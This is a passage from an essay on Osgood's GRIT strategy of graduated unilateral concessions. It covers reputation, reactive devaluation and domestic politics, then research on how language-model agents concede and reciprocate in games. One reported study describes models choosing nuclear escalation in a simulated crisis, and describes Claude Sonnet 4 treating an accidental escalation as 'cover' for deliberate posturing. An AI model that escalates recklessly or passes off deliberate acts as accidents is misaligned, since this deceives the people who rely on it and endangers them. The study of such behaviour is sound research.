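Good behaviour at low stakes can be uninformative even when nobody plans to deceive. In *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, participants played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas at several stakes. In a separate game, played once for 1,000 yen, 40 of them cooperated fully and 151 did not cooperate at all. At low stakes, the 40 cooperated 90% of the time and the 151 cooperated 71.5% of the time. At high stakes, the figures were 82.5% and 24.5%. The 40 were 21% of these 191 people. They made about 25% of the cooperative choices at low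 stakes, so seeing someone cooperate there barely raised the chance that the person was one of the 40. At high stakes, they made about 47%.

Graduation partly answers Wheeler, because each larger step is a new test at higher stakes. Osgood's rule of varying the field also helps, since an adversary then has to behave well on several issues, not only the one it cares least about. His insistence on acting without a bargain may make the replies more informative. *Trust cooperation and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* finds that when one state strictly rewards cooperation and punishes defection, a hostile state has a strong incentive to cooperate for now, so its cooperation is weaker evidence of its intentions. If A's next concession does not depend on a reply, B has less to gain by faking one. But A gives up some of the short-term cooperation that strict reciprocity would have extracted from a hostile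 B. Osgood's third rule also restores some of B's incentive to fake a reply, since it promises larger concessions to an opponent that responds.

An insincere side could still betray the other at the largest step, because no bigger gain would follow to give it a reason to keep cooperating. Its replies to smaller steps can make that betrayal less likely but can't rule it out. Osgood's first rule limits the possible damage by excluding the capacity for nuclear retaliation from the concessions. Governments have also tended to change methods before reaching the largest step. After Gorbachev's unilateral troop cut, the two alliances moved to a treaty with inspections, so neither had to judge from earlier small concessions whether the other would keep to large ones.

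## Does making the first concession look weak?

Osgood's rules on security keep a government able to defend itself, but its adversary must also believe that it will. Suppose A stops patrolling a strait after months of harassment by B's ships. B may conclude that harassment works and start harassing A's fishing boats too. C, which has its own quarrel with A, may draw the same lesson. GRIT could make matters worse, because under rule 9 A keeps making concessions for a time while B gives nothing in return. When A does stand firm, B may not believe that A is serious, and A may have to fight over something that early firmness would have protected peacefully.

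The best-known version of this fear comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), which argued that a country's commitments depend on one another. The United States had to respond to a Soviet move in one place, or Soviet leaders would stop believing that it would respond anywhere else. Schelling also described how small retreats add up. In his example, a parent tells a child not to go into the water, but lets it pass when the child puts in only his feet. Before long the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

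### The chain store and its rivals

Game theorists study the same problem through a story about shops that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local trader decides whether to open a rival shop. If the trader opens one, the chain decides whether to share the market or start a price war.

| | Chain gets | Trader gets |
|---|---|---|
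| Trader stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Trader opens, chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Trader opens, chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market. The trader in the 19th town can work this out, and so can every trader before him, so the chain shares in all 20 towns. Selten found this reasoning correct but unconvincing, and thought a sensible chain would fight early on.

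In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt is enough to make fighting sensible. Suppose the traders see one chance in a thousand that the chain enjoys price wars and would fight every time. An ordinary chain would now fight in the early towns too, because a single retreat would prove that it was ordinary, and every later trader would open a shop. A trader gains 1 point by opening if the chain shares the market and loses 1 if it fights, so he stays out when a fight is more likely than not. Kreps and Wilson's solution implies that he stays out as long as the doubt exceeds (1/2)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of towns left, counting his own. Since (1/2)¹⁰ is just under one in a thousand, the traders in the first eleven towns stay out. If the first trader opened anyway, the chain would gain 2 points by sharing the market instead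 of fighting, but lose at least 30 in the next ten towns.

The earlier formula for a first concession left out losses of this kind. Let *L* be the further loss, in the same points, that A suffers if B exploits the concession and others take note. A suffers it with probability 1 − *q*, so the initiative pays if

2*qd*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1 + *d*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*L*

So with *d* = 0.9, *q* must be at least (1.9 + *L*)/(18.9 + *L*). The table also gives the figure for concessions a tenth of the size, under the same assumptions about how they grow.

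| *L* for a full-size concession | *q* needed, full size | *q* needed, tenth size, if *L* stays the same | *q* needed, tenth size, if *L* shrinks too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

Twenty points is a heavy loss, equal to what A would gain from ten rounds of restored cooperation. The concession is still worth making if A thinks B is somewhat more likely than not to respond. Making it smaller helps a great deal if observers judge it by its size, but hardly helps if they treat any concession as a retreat.

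In the formula, A's reputation suffers only if B does not reciprocate. If observers thought less of A either way, A would need a *q* of about 0.37 at *L* = 5 to justify a concession, and above *L* = 17 no concession would be worthwhile, even if A were certain of a response. So the objection depends on how much a retreat damages a reputation and whether observers regard a voluntary first step as a retreat.

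### Do adversaries remember a retreat?

Political scientists in the 1990s and 2000s found little evidence that backing down makes a state look weak. Ted Hopf reported that Soviet leaders did not use American conduct in peripheral regions to predict what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. Jonathan Mercer argued from psychology that people explain an adversary's unwelcome acts by its character and its welcome acts by circumstances. By this reasoning, the other side welcomes a retreat and attributes it to circumstances, so the state that retreated does not gain a reputation for weakness. Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and Soviet–American relations in the Cold War, and found that leaders judged their opponents by power and interests, not by their record of backing down.

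If these scholars are right, *L* is close to zero. But a remark Hitler made to his generals in August 1939 is hard to reconcile with their view. He said that Germany's enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich, where Britain and France had given way over Czechoslovakia the year before.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, think that the sceptics looked for evidence of reputation in the wrong place. During a crisis, leaders discuss new information such as troop movements. They have no reason to mention an opponent's earlier retreats, because they have already taken these into account in estimating how much the opponent cares. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister had concluded from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain always made a deal and would not use force. Anyone who studied only the weeks after the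 invasion would miss this.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested whether yielding invites further challenges, using data on 2,332 militarised incidents between states from 1816 to 2001. They recorded a state as having yielded if it gave in without using force, and reduced the weight of that record by a tenth each year. After they allowed for how often each state got into disputes, a state that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Countries that had taken no part in the earlier dispute were also more likely to challenge a state that had yielded, by about 60%. The higher risk persisted after the state changed leaders.

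These figures give a rough idea of *L*. Suppose a government normally faces one challenge every five years. If yielding doubles that rate at first and the effect fades by a tenth a year, the government will face about one extra challenge over the next decade. *L* is then the loss from one more militarised dispute, which could range from a border scuffle to a war.

States that yield may have weaknesses that would have attracted challenges anyway. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for military strength, alliances and geography, and still found a link between yielding and later challenges when they compared the same pair of states at different times. Such weaknesses therefore probably explain only part of the link. A more important limit for judging GRIT is that their measure covers only states that gave in during a militarised dispute. They left out compromises because an observer could interpret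 a compromise either way, and their data include no unilateral initiatives made in quiet times.

The theory behind their test gives a reason to expect a smaller loss from such initiatives. A state that receives a demand refuses if it cares a great deal about the issue and accepts if it cares little, so observers can learn from its answer how much it cares. They learn less from a concession that nobody demanded. It shows that the government values what it gave up less than a chance of better relations, which might also be true of a very resolute government.

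The dispute continued in the online magazine War on the Rocks, where Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo pointed out that governments making concessions to separatist rebels face more challenges than those that hold firm. A critic replied there that states do not act as if they must intervene in one country to coerce another, but accepted that a state's record probably influences how adversaries see it. Jervis and two colleagues reviewed several newer books in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2021). They saw a step towards consensus that reputation matters, and thought the books helped to show when it does.

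### How onlookers judge resolve

Survey experiments can vary a country's past behaviour while holding its strength constant, which historical data never quite allow. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021) varied several features of a dispute at once and found that ordinary citizens reason like "intuitive deterrence theorists". They judge a country's resolve by its military capabilities, its stakes in the dispute, its costly signals and its past behaviour. A small concession barely changes a country's capabilities or stakes, so it should do limited damage when the country is visibly strong and has obvious interests to defend.

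A leader's earlier statements also affect whether a concession looks weak. In an experiment that tracked people's impressions of a leader over a series of dealings, early impressions shaped later ones, and the leader's reputation for resolve rose or fell depending on whether he met the expectations his statements had created. A government that announces a concession and makes it on the promised day has kept its word, unlike one that issues a threat and then backs down.

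Observers can draw opposite conclusions from the same act. When Chinese forces crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait during exercises, many foreigners saw a readiness to use force, while others saw a government that would not carry out its threats. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (2026) proposes that people's feelings about a country affect how resolved they think it is. If so, a country can't fully control how people who already despise it will interpret its first concession.

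Apologies are a hard test of whether conciliation looks weak, because a state that apologises visibly lowers itself. In two surveys of nearly 8,000 Americans in total, researchers described a future Russian leader who either did or did not apologise for the invasion of Ukraine. In the first survey, when Russia remained undemocratic, 67% viewed it favourably after an apology and 24% without one. The apology did not make Russia look weaker in either survey, even when Ukraine rejected it. For some concessions, then, *L* may be close to zero among onlookers, and the initiator may even gain goodwill. But the apology was hypothetical and gave up nothing material, and a rival with a claim on Russian territory might have judged it differently from American survey respondents.

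### Do Osgood's rules make the loss smaller?

Declaring the policy first and announcing each step should help observers tell a planned concession from a forced one. A government that breaks under pressure usually gives way on the issue where it is being pressed, when the pressure becomes unbearable. A government following a declared plan takes steps in several fields, on dates its opponent did not choose. The experiment on leaders' statements suggests that declaring the plan would help, provided the government keeps to it. But the declaration also makes interruptions more awkward, because the government looks erratic if it abandons its policy after one provocation and soft if it carries on as if nothing had happened.

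Small concessions limit the damage to a state's reputation only if observers judge them by size, and past disputes suggest that the subject matters at least as much. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a state that had backed down over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Backing down over other matters had no clear effect on territorial challenges. Giving up a few hundred metres of disputed land may therefore do more harm than closing a whole radio station. Osgood advised states to start small and to start in the regions of least tension, and the second may protect a reputation better than the first.

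Osgood's first two rules preserve the means to retaliate, but an opponent may still doubt the will to use them. Argentina knew that Britain had a navy when it seized the Falklands. A proportionate response, such as retaking a border post that the opponent has seized, does more to show will. A government that responds this way has not yielded, and if it succeeds, it gains a record of victory. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data, a state that had not fought to a victory in the past ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had done so the year before. Lindskold's 1976 experiment gave little evidence that a side must prove its toughness before it conciliates, so a government can make the first concession and retaliate only if the opponent exploits it.

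Osgood's ten rules do not forbid concessions made under threat, but his method makes them unlikely because the initiator picks the time and place of every step. This probably protects the initiator's reputation better than anything else in the strategy. Kennedy, for example, hid a concession he made under threat but publicly announced one he made later. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the missile crisis, his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within a few months, provided that the Soviet side kept the arrangement secret. The following June, Kennedy announced his halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in a public speech. Neither concession weakened the United States much militarily, since the missiles in Turkey were obsolete.

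However, some pressure is always present in a long rivalry, so the other side can claim that its pressure worked. Many Americans credited Reagan's arms build-up for Gorbachev's concessions, whatever Gorbachev's own reasons were. Such a claim can make the next American government more inclined to try pressure again.

### When the other side suspects a trick

A distrustful adversary may instead mistake the concession for a trap, or assume that anything its enemy offers cannot be worth much. The psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues called the second reaction reactive devaluation. In 1986 they asked American pedestrians about a plan to halve long-range nuclear weapons at once and then eliminate all nuclear weapons over about fifteen years. Gorbachev had proposed the plan, but the researchers told different people that it came from different sources.

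| Source given | Share who thought the plan even-handed or good for the United States |
|---|---|
| President Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed strategic analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

People can value a concession less simply because it has been offered. Ross and his colleagues questioned students at Stanford when many wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa. One compromise plan was to sell some shares immediately, and the other was to set a deadline for selling them all. When students believed the university was about to adopt the deadline plan, 85% thought the immediate plan was the bigger concession. When they believed it was about to adopt the immediate plan, only 40% thought so.

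Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found the same pattern in a violent conflict. Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both thought less of a Palestinian plan when the researchers attributed it to the other side. Jewish hawks, but not Jewish doves, saw even a proposal from their own dovish government as bad for their people and good for the Palestinians.

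Some of this suspicion is reasonable, because an opponent usually knows which terms suit it. GRIT avoids part of the problem, since the initiator proposes no terms for the other side to suspect. A stops its flights along the border whether or not B likes the idea. But B can still tell itself that A's aircraft were worn out and that A would have grounded them anyway.

A larger sacrifice doesn't necessarily overcome this suspicion. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, surveyed Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least were the most willing to change their minds in response to a costly signal, so the signal widened disagreement between hawks and doves. Initiators may also not notice that they have failed to convince the other side. *Interstate Conciliation in the Shadow of Deep Historical Grievances* (2026) reports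 experiments in Japan and China on apologies for war atrocities. Japanese respondents thought the apologies significantly more sincere than Chinese respondents did, but also underestimated how willing the Chinese were to conciliate. An initiator could therefore give up too soon, even though the other side was more willing to respond than it seemed.

A larger first concession is less likely to look like a trick but more likely to look weak. Two survey experiments in 2021 show how hard it can be to avoid both impressions. Researchers told a total of more than 4,500 American adults about a future Russian leader who closed military bases in the Arctic, and asked whether the United States should close some of its own.

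| Balance in the Arctic | Russia closes one base | Russia closes most of its bases |
|---|---|---|
| United States stronger, 9 bases to 7 | 37% would reciprocate | 45% would reciprocate |
| Russia stronger, 9 bases to 7 | 18% would reciprocate | 44% would reciprocate |

When the stronger side closed a single base, it got very little in return, because respondents did not want the United States to reduce its forces while it was still behind. Laboratory experiments on relative power suggest that conciliation works best when it comes from the stronger side, but that side may have to offer more than a token gesture. It can do so at less risk because it has more to spare.

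The researchers also checked whether respondents were answering a peaceful gesture because they thought whoever made it was easy to exploit, and found no support for this. That is useful evidence against the objection that conceding first looks weak, though people who want to exploit a concession may not admit it in a survey.

### Hawks, doves and the audience at home

A leader also has to worry about looking weak to voters. In a 2017 experiment (Mattes and Weeks 2018), 1,200 Americans read about an imaginary president in 2027, described as either a hawk, who prefers force and pressure, or a dove, who prefers diplomacy. In some versions he withdrew troops from the Arctic and cancelled exercises there to improve relations with China, and in others he changed nothing. The gesture raised disapproval of a dove by 35 percentage points and of a hawk by 12.

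The gap in approval between hawks and doves remained after respondents learned how China had replied. If China took advantage of the gesture, approval fell for both kinds of president, but more for the dove. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk's approval rose above the level for leaving things alone, while the dove's stayed below it. Respondents reasoned that a hawk would not make peace unless it served the country, and they took him for a moderate. From a series of such experiments, Mattes and Weeks (2019) concluded in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* that hawks are in a better domestic position than doves to begin a reconciliation.

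Voters will forgive a first concession from a hawkish leader, but his adversary is more likely to suspect it than one from a dove. In the Arctic experiment where the United States was stronger, about 30% of Americans supported reciprocating when a hawkish Russian leader closed one base. Support was 16 points higher when the leader was a dove, and respondents were 31 points more likely to believe that a dove wanted peace. A larger gesture did not significantly narrow the gap.

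Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, adds that most international rivalries include at least one leader who faces no real election. Such a leader doesn't need to persuade voters that peace is wise, so a dove in that position can act on his preferences. Goldfien examined the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel. In both, a dove with little electoral accountability (Gorbachev, Sadat) made the bold opening moves toward an elected hawk (Reagan, Begin). The hawks could win support for an agreement at home, and the doves were attractive partners because they were eager. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and Goldfien chose these partly because they had the same pairing, but they suggest that an elected hawk may find it easier to answer a concession than to make the first one.

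### When a small step looks like a choice

A government can probably go first without much harm to its reputation if nobody is threatening it over the same matter and the concession doesn't concern land or anything else that other rivals also claim. It helps if observers already expect it to defend itself. South Korea met these conditions fairly well when it stopped its loudspeaker broadcasts in June 2025. The North had sent no balloons for months, so the South was not conceding in order to stop them. The step involved no territory, and the South had a strong army and an American ally.

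South Korea's restraint after the mine blast of September 2026 was a harder case, because it came right after its soldiers were injured. When Kim Yo Jong made her loudspeaker threat a month later, she had been complaining about South Korean warning shots and broadcasts at the border. Those were signs of firmness, which makes it harder to blame the threat on restraint, as a believer in deterrence might.

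Small concessions will probably look weak when made in response to an ultimatum, however carefully the government explains them. They are also risky soon after a government has backed down elsewhere, because observers will interpret the new concession in light of the earlier one. A government in that position may do better to seek a simultaneous exchange, in which neither side goes first. A weaker state has a similar problem, because others may assume it had no alternative. It can reduce this problem by giving up something it could clearly have kept, such as an entry ban on the other side's scientists.

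Never making the first concession is also risky. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model two sides that keep escalating until one gives way or a disaster happens, such as an unintended war. The side that gives way gets 1, the side that prevails gets 1 plus whatever prevailing is worth to it, and both get 0 in a disaster. Each side knows only its own value for prevailing. If that value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, their formula gives a 13% chance of disaster. If the range extends to 2, the chance is 21%, and if it extends to 5, the chance is 35%. Leaders who treat every quarrel as a test of their country's resolve raise the value of prevailing. If both sides do this, war becomes more likely, even though a reputation for resolve is supposed to prevent it.

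## Do AI agents offer and return concessions?

Companies already use AI agents, meaning AI systems that choose and carry out actions over many steps, to negotiate contracts, allocate computing power and bid in markets, according to Zúñiga Bolívar (2026). Most of these agents run on large language models. Like Osgood's adversaries, two agents that deal with each other repeatedly must choose whether to concede first, whether to return a concession and how long to retaliate. Researchers have tested AI agents with many of the games they once gave to students.

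### A nuclear crisis between language models

In the experiment closest to Osgood's own subject, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The action came from a list of 30 verbal descriptions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was changed knew that this was an accident.

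Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from "Minimal Concession" to "Complete Surrender". No model ever chose one, though losing models sometimes reduced their violence. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 45 moves, or about 7% of the total.

The models' written reasoning often treated a concession as a loss of reputation. In one game against itself, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised that both sides were in a dangerous spiral, but chose a large nuclear campaign because, if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". This is an extreme version of Schelling's argument about connected commitments. In another game, the same model identified "a classic security dilemma spiral" and de-escalated, so recognising the spiral did not by itself determine what it would do.

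Escalation seldom made the other side retreat. After 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that included alerts and threats, opponents de-escalated 25% of the time. After the use of battlefield nuclear weapons or anything stronger, the figure was 18%. (Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for his university's website, attaches the 25% to battlefield weapons, but the paper's figure covers all nuclear-level actions.)

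GPT-5.2 also did badly when it showed restraint. It mostly held back in games without a deadline, and it wrote that Claude was probably "interpreting restraint as weakness". It lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight. But three games in the same scenario show that the result of restraint depended on the opponent.

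| Players | Highest level reached | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Use of battlefield nuclear weapons | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and itself | Nuclear alerts and posturing | 40, the maximum |

Two restrained players avoided a spiral for the whole game, though one of them slowly lost territory throughout.

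Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and gave the models a reason to explain themselves. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 instead reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and Payne saw the same pattern in several others. This is the opposite of contrite tit-for-tat, which requires a player to accept punishment for its own mistake.

Payne offers two explanations for the unused concessions. Training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design suggests a third explanation. Every game had a winner, and most ended in a knockout, so the two sides had little to gain jointly from reducing tension. In some scenarios, the aggressor was also told that the opportunity might not come again. A concession in the middle of such a crisis is a retreat under pressure,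 which Osgood's method was meant to avoid. The simulation is good evidence that these models do not volunteer concessions when they are trying to win, but weaker evidence about disputes in which both sides could gain.

### Forgiving a defection

Both sides can gain from cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The best-known early result on how language models play it comes from *Playing repeated games with large language models*, which Elif Akata and colleagues circulated in 2023 and *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2025. After a single defection by the other player, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even if the other player went back to cooperating. One accidental defection would have ended GRIT with such a partner. But GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player might make mistakes, so its harshness depended partly on the prompt.

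Later models have varied widely. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from three companies in tournaments against ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and its generous version. Strategies that scored well had more copies in the next phase. Google's models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models, including GPT-4o mini, kept cooperating, which was disastrous among hostile opponents. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving and often restored cooperation even after being exploited, but it appeared in only one of the seven tournaments, and the researchers ran each tournament only once. Claude Sonnet 4's conduct in the nuclear crisis also shows that a later model from the same company may be less forgiving in a different setting.

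Zúñiga Bolívar tested four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote complete cooperative, aggressive and neutral strategies instead of choosing moves, then turned them into computer programs. The programs played 1,000-round games, and in a simulated population of twelve agents the successful types replaced the others until only one type was left.

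Starting from equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style, and neutral strategies narrowly won the other two. When each move had a 10% chance of being flipped by error, aggressive strategies won more often in all twelve combinations. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the plainest prompt, the share of runs they won rose from 2% to 24%. With errors and a starting population that was two thirds aggressive, aggressive strategies won between 52% and 77% of the runs. Noise therefore hurts strategies written by language models much as it hurts tit-for-tat. But these results measure how well the models plan, and a model choosing each move as it goes may not follow the plan it would have written.

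During a long run of mutual defection, an agent may also mistake a reciprocator for a committed defector. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) examined this in one small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning and measured which strategy it attributed to its opponent at that point. Against tit-for-tat, its final identification was wrong in almost half the rounds. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook the tit-for-tat player for one that always defects, and so it kept defecting.

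The model could see only the last ten rounds. After ten straight rounds of mutual defection, it could no longer see the opponent's cooperative opening, and the visible record was the same for both kinds of opponent. A single cooperative move would have distinguished them, but the model rarely tried one. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong answer, it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. An outside party that made the first concession would supply the evidence that such a model fails to look for, but that party would have to keep some means of retaliation. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23.

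*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how long suspicion lasts by counting how often agents paid to check a teammate's work. Three copies of a model played a survival game with a scripted partner. Checking an answer cost a coin, and relying on a wrong one could be fatal. With a reliable partner, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. When the partner failed in the first game and was then reliable for ten, they made 2.1 and 1.2 checks a game, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the partner's team about as often as it would have checked a team with no record.

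The timing of the failures mattered more than their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at a partner that had failed twice in a row, and 24% at one that had failed twice far apart, which is about an even share among four players. An agent trying to repair a relationship would benefit from avoiding two mistakes close together. Chen's players all wanted the same outcome, so a failure meant incompetence, but suspicion of an adversary might last longer.

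### Apologies, messages and low bids

Models apologise readily, but it is less clear what they do next. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro between August and October 2026. They told two copies of the same model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone, let each decide whether to apologise, showed each the other's decision, and then asked both for their next move. In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also take on part of the other's penalty.

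Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both sides had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after being exploited and then defected, even when its opponent cooperated. When one side had defected and paid compensation with its apology, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro went on to mutual cooperation, but Claude and Mistral did not. In laboratory experiments with people by Bottom and colleagues, material amends worked better than words, but with these models the effect of compensation depended on which model paid it and which received it.

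The experiment is a limited test of GRIT. The models chose whether to pay, so paying may have accompanied cooperation without causing it. Each model was paired only with itself. The experiment stopped after one further move, so it doesn't show whether models that ignored the first gesture would have responded to a second or third.

Messages can greatly increase cooperation when the agents' interests do not conflict. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 play a four-player stag hunt, in which everyone does best if all cooperate. Without communication, they never cooperated. When each could send one word beforehand, they cooperated 96.7% of the time.

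The same researchers then tested the models in a public goods game, in which four players pay into a shared pot, the experimenters multiply the pot, and the players split it equally. With a multiplier of 1.6, each token a player contributes returns only 0.4 to that player, so players are tempted to withhold their tokens. Allowing messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5, because agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and costly punishment. With a multiplier of 4, a player gets back the full value of each token contributed, so withholding tokens gains nothing. Messages then brought contributions to 100% and raised payoffs. A message that isn't backed by a sacrifice can therefore leave its sender more exposed, which fits Osgood's view that deeds have to clarify words.

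*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a concession made through action. Two agents running Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource, and each paid what it bid. If both act selfishly, each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares and earn 0.9 each. The prompt included this comparison, along with advice to signal with a low bid, match the other agent's low bid and punish exploitation. One agent dropped to 0.1 while the other dropped only to 0.2. The first agent earned 0.57 that round and decided to stay at 0.1, reasoning that the other had not yet seen its low bid and would probably match it.

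By being patient, the first agent gave up about 0.37 to keep its signal clear, since it could have earned about 0.94 by bidding 0.43 if the other agent had stayed at 0.2. Osgood asked for this persistence, though the prompt had almost prescribed the opening move. When the prompt told agents to maximise only the current round's profit, they went back to selfish bidding.

Yao and colleagues also fitted equations to the agents' behaviour. The weight an agent gave to joint welfare fell almost to zero as soon as the other side bid above the cooperative level. This weight depends on the other side's latest move and the rounds remaining, not on older offences, so it would recover as soon as the other side returned to the cooperative level. In Chen's experiment, by contrast, a partner's early failure still reduced trust in it ten games later. Chen's direct measurements of several models are stronger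 evidence, because the equation covers only one family of models under one kind of prompt.

### Slow replies and rising demands

Under GRIT, the initiator waits before retaliating, and its partner may misunderstand the delay. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had pairs of agents running on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 play a real-time prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. Moves took effect after a delay of up to 20 seconds, and the agents' prompt mentioned the delay.

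Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell substantially at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. At 5 seconds one agent wrote, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and defected again. With a delay that long, an agent can profit from defecting before the other retaliates, and the other then profits in turn. At 20 seconds the punishment came so late that fewer of these chains of defection formed. Nishimoto and colleagues had given all the agents an agreeable but anxious and careless personality, and agreeable agents tended to go back to cooperating soon after defecting, so less agreeable agents might not recover at long delays. At the middle delays, an initiator should say why it is not retaliating, since agents took silence as a sign that they could keep defecting.

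Bargaining in small steps can also fail. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two agents negotiate over road space, one representing self-driving cars and the other human-driven cars. Both ran on Gemma3-12B, a small open model from Google. In each of up to five rounds, an agent sent a message and claimed a share of the road, and the two reached agreement when their claims were compatible. Of 1,080 negotiations, 750 ended in agreement and 330 broke down.

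Zhou and colleagues looked for a pattern of escalation in which one agent sends a pushy or dismissive message and the other responds by raising its claim. The pattern appeared in all 330 breakdowns and in about 20 of the 750 agreements (2.7%). The rules partly explain this difference. A breakdown always lasts five rounds and so has more chances to contain the pattern, and a rising claim makes the two claims harder to reconcile. The researchers call the link an association. They used the same model to write and label the messages.

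Their data also show that, in the negotiations that succeeded, an agent that received a pushy message more often lowered its claim, even when its reply was just as combative. An agent that judged its partner only by the tone of the messages would have missed these concessions, just as a government that read only the Soviet press in the spring of 1963 would have missed Soviet concessions.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

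Language models start with habits picked up from text, while reinforcement learning agents try actions and shift towards those that earn more reward. Two agents that learn this way usually end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because with the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), defecting earns more in any single round whatever the other agent does.

Suppose B cooperates with probability *y*. In the current round A expects 3*y* from cooperating and 5*y* + (1 − *y*), or 4*y* + 1, from defecting, so cooperating costs it 1 + *y*. A can recover this only through B's next move. Let *r* be how much more likely B is to cooperate after A has cooperated than after A has defected. If A cooperates with probability *x*, having B cooperate is worth 4 − *x* to A. With later rounds discounted by *d*, cooperating pays when

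*dr*(4 − *x*) ≥ 1 + *y*

If *d* is 0.9 and both cooperate half the time, *r* must be at least about 0.48. A tit-for-tat player has an *r* of 1, but an untrained agent responds much the same way whatever A did, so its *r* is close to 0. Each agent therefore learns to defect before the other has learned to reciprocate. Once both always defect, neither sees the reciprocity that would teach it to cooperate.

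Jakob Foerster and colleagues addressed this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018) with a learner that predicts how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns next, and adjusts accordingly. Ordinary learners treat the other agent's behaviour as fixed. Two of the new learners arrived at something close to tit-for-tat, where ordinary learners defected. This is closer to Osgood's thinking than copying is, because the agent chooses its behaviour for its effect on what the other side learns. The method needs the other agent's internal settings, or an estimate of them, and it assumes that the other is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use it.

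Chris Lu and colleagues avoided both requirements in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022). Their agent treats the other's whole course of learning as one long game and learns by trial and error how to steer it. It reached cooperation when both sides trained this way but learned to extort ordinary learners, so the ability to shape another learner does not by itself make an agent conciliatory. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Juan Duque and colleagues built something close to reciprocity into the learning process with a simpler rule, under which an agent favours actions that benefit the other when its own dealings with the other have gone well so far.

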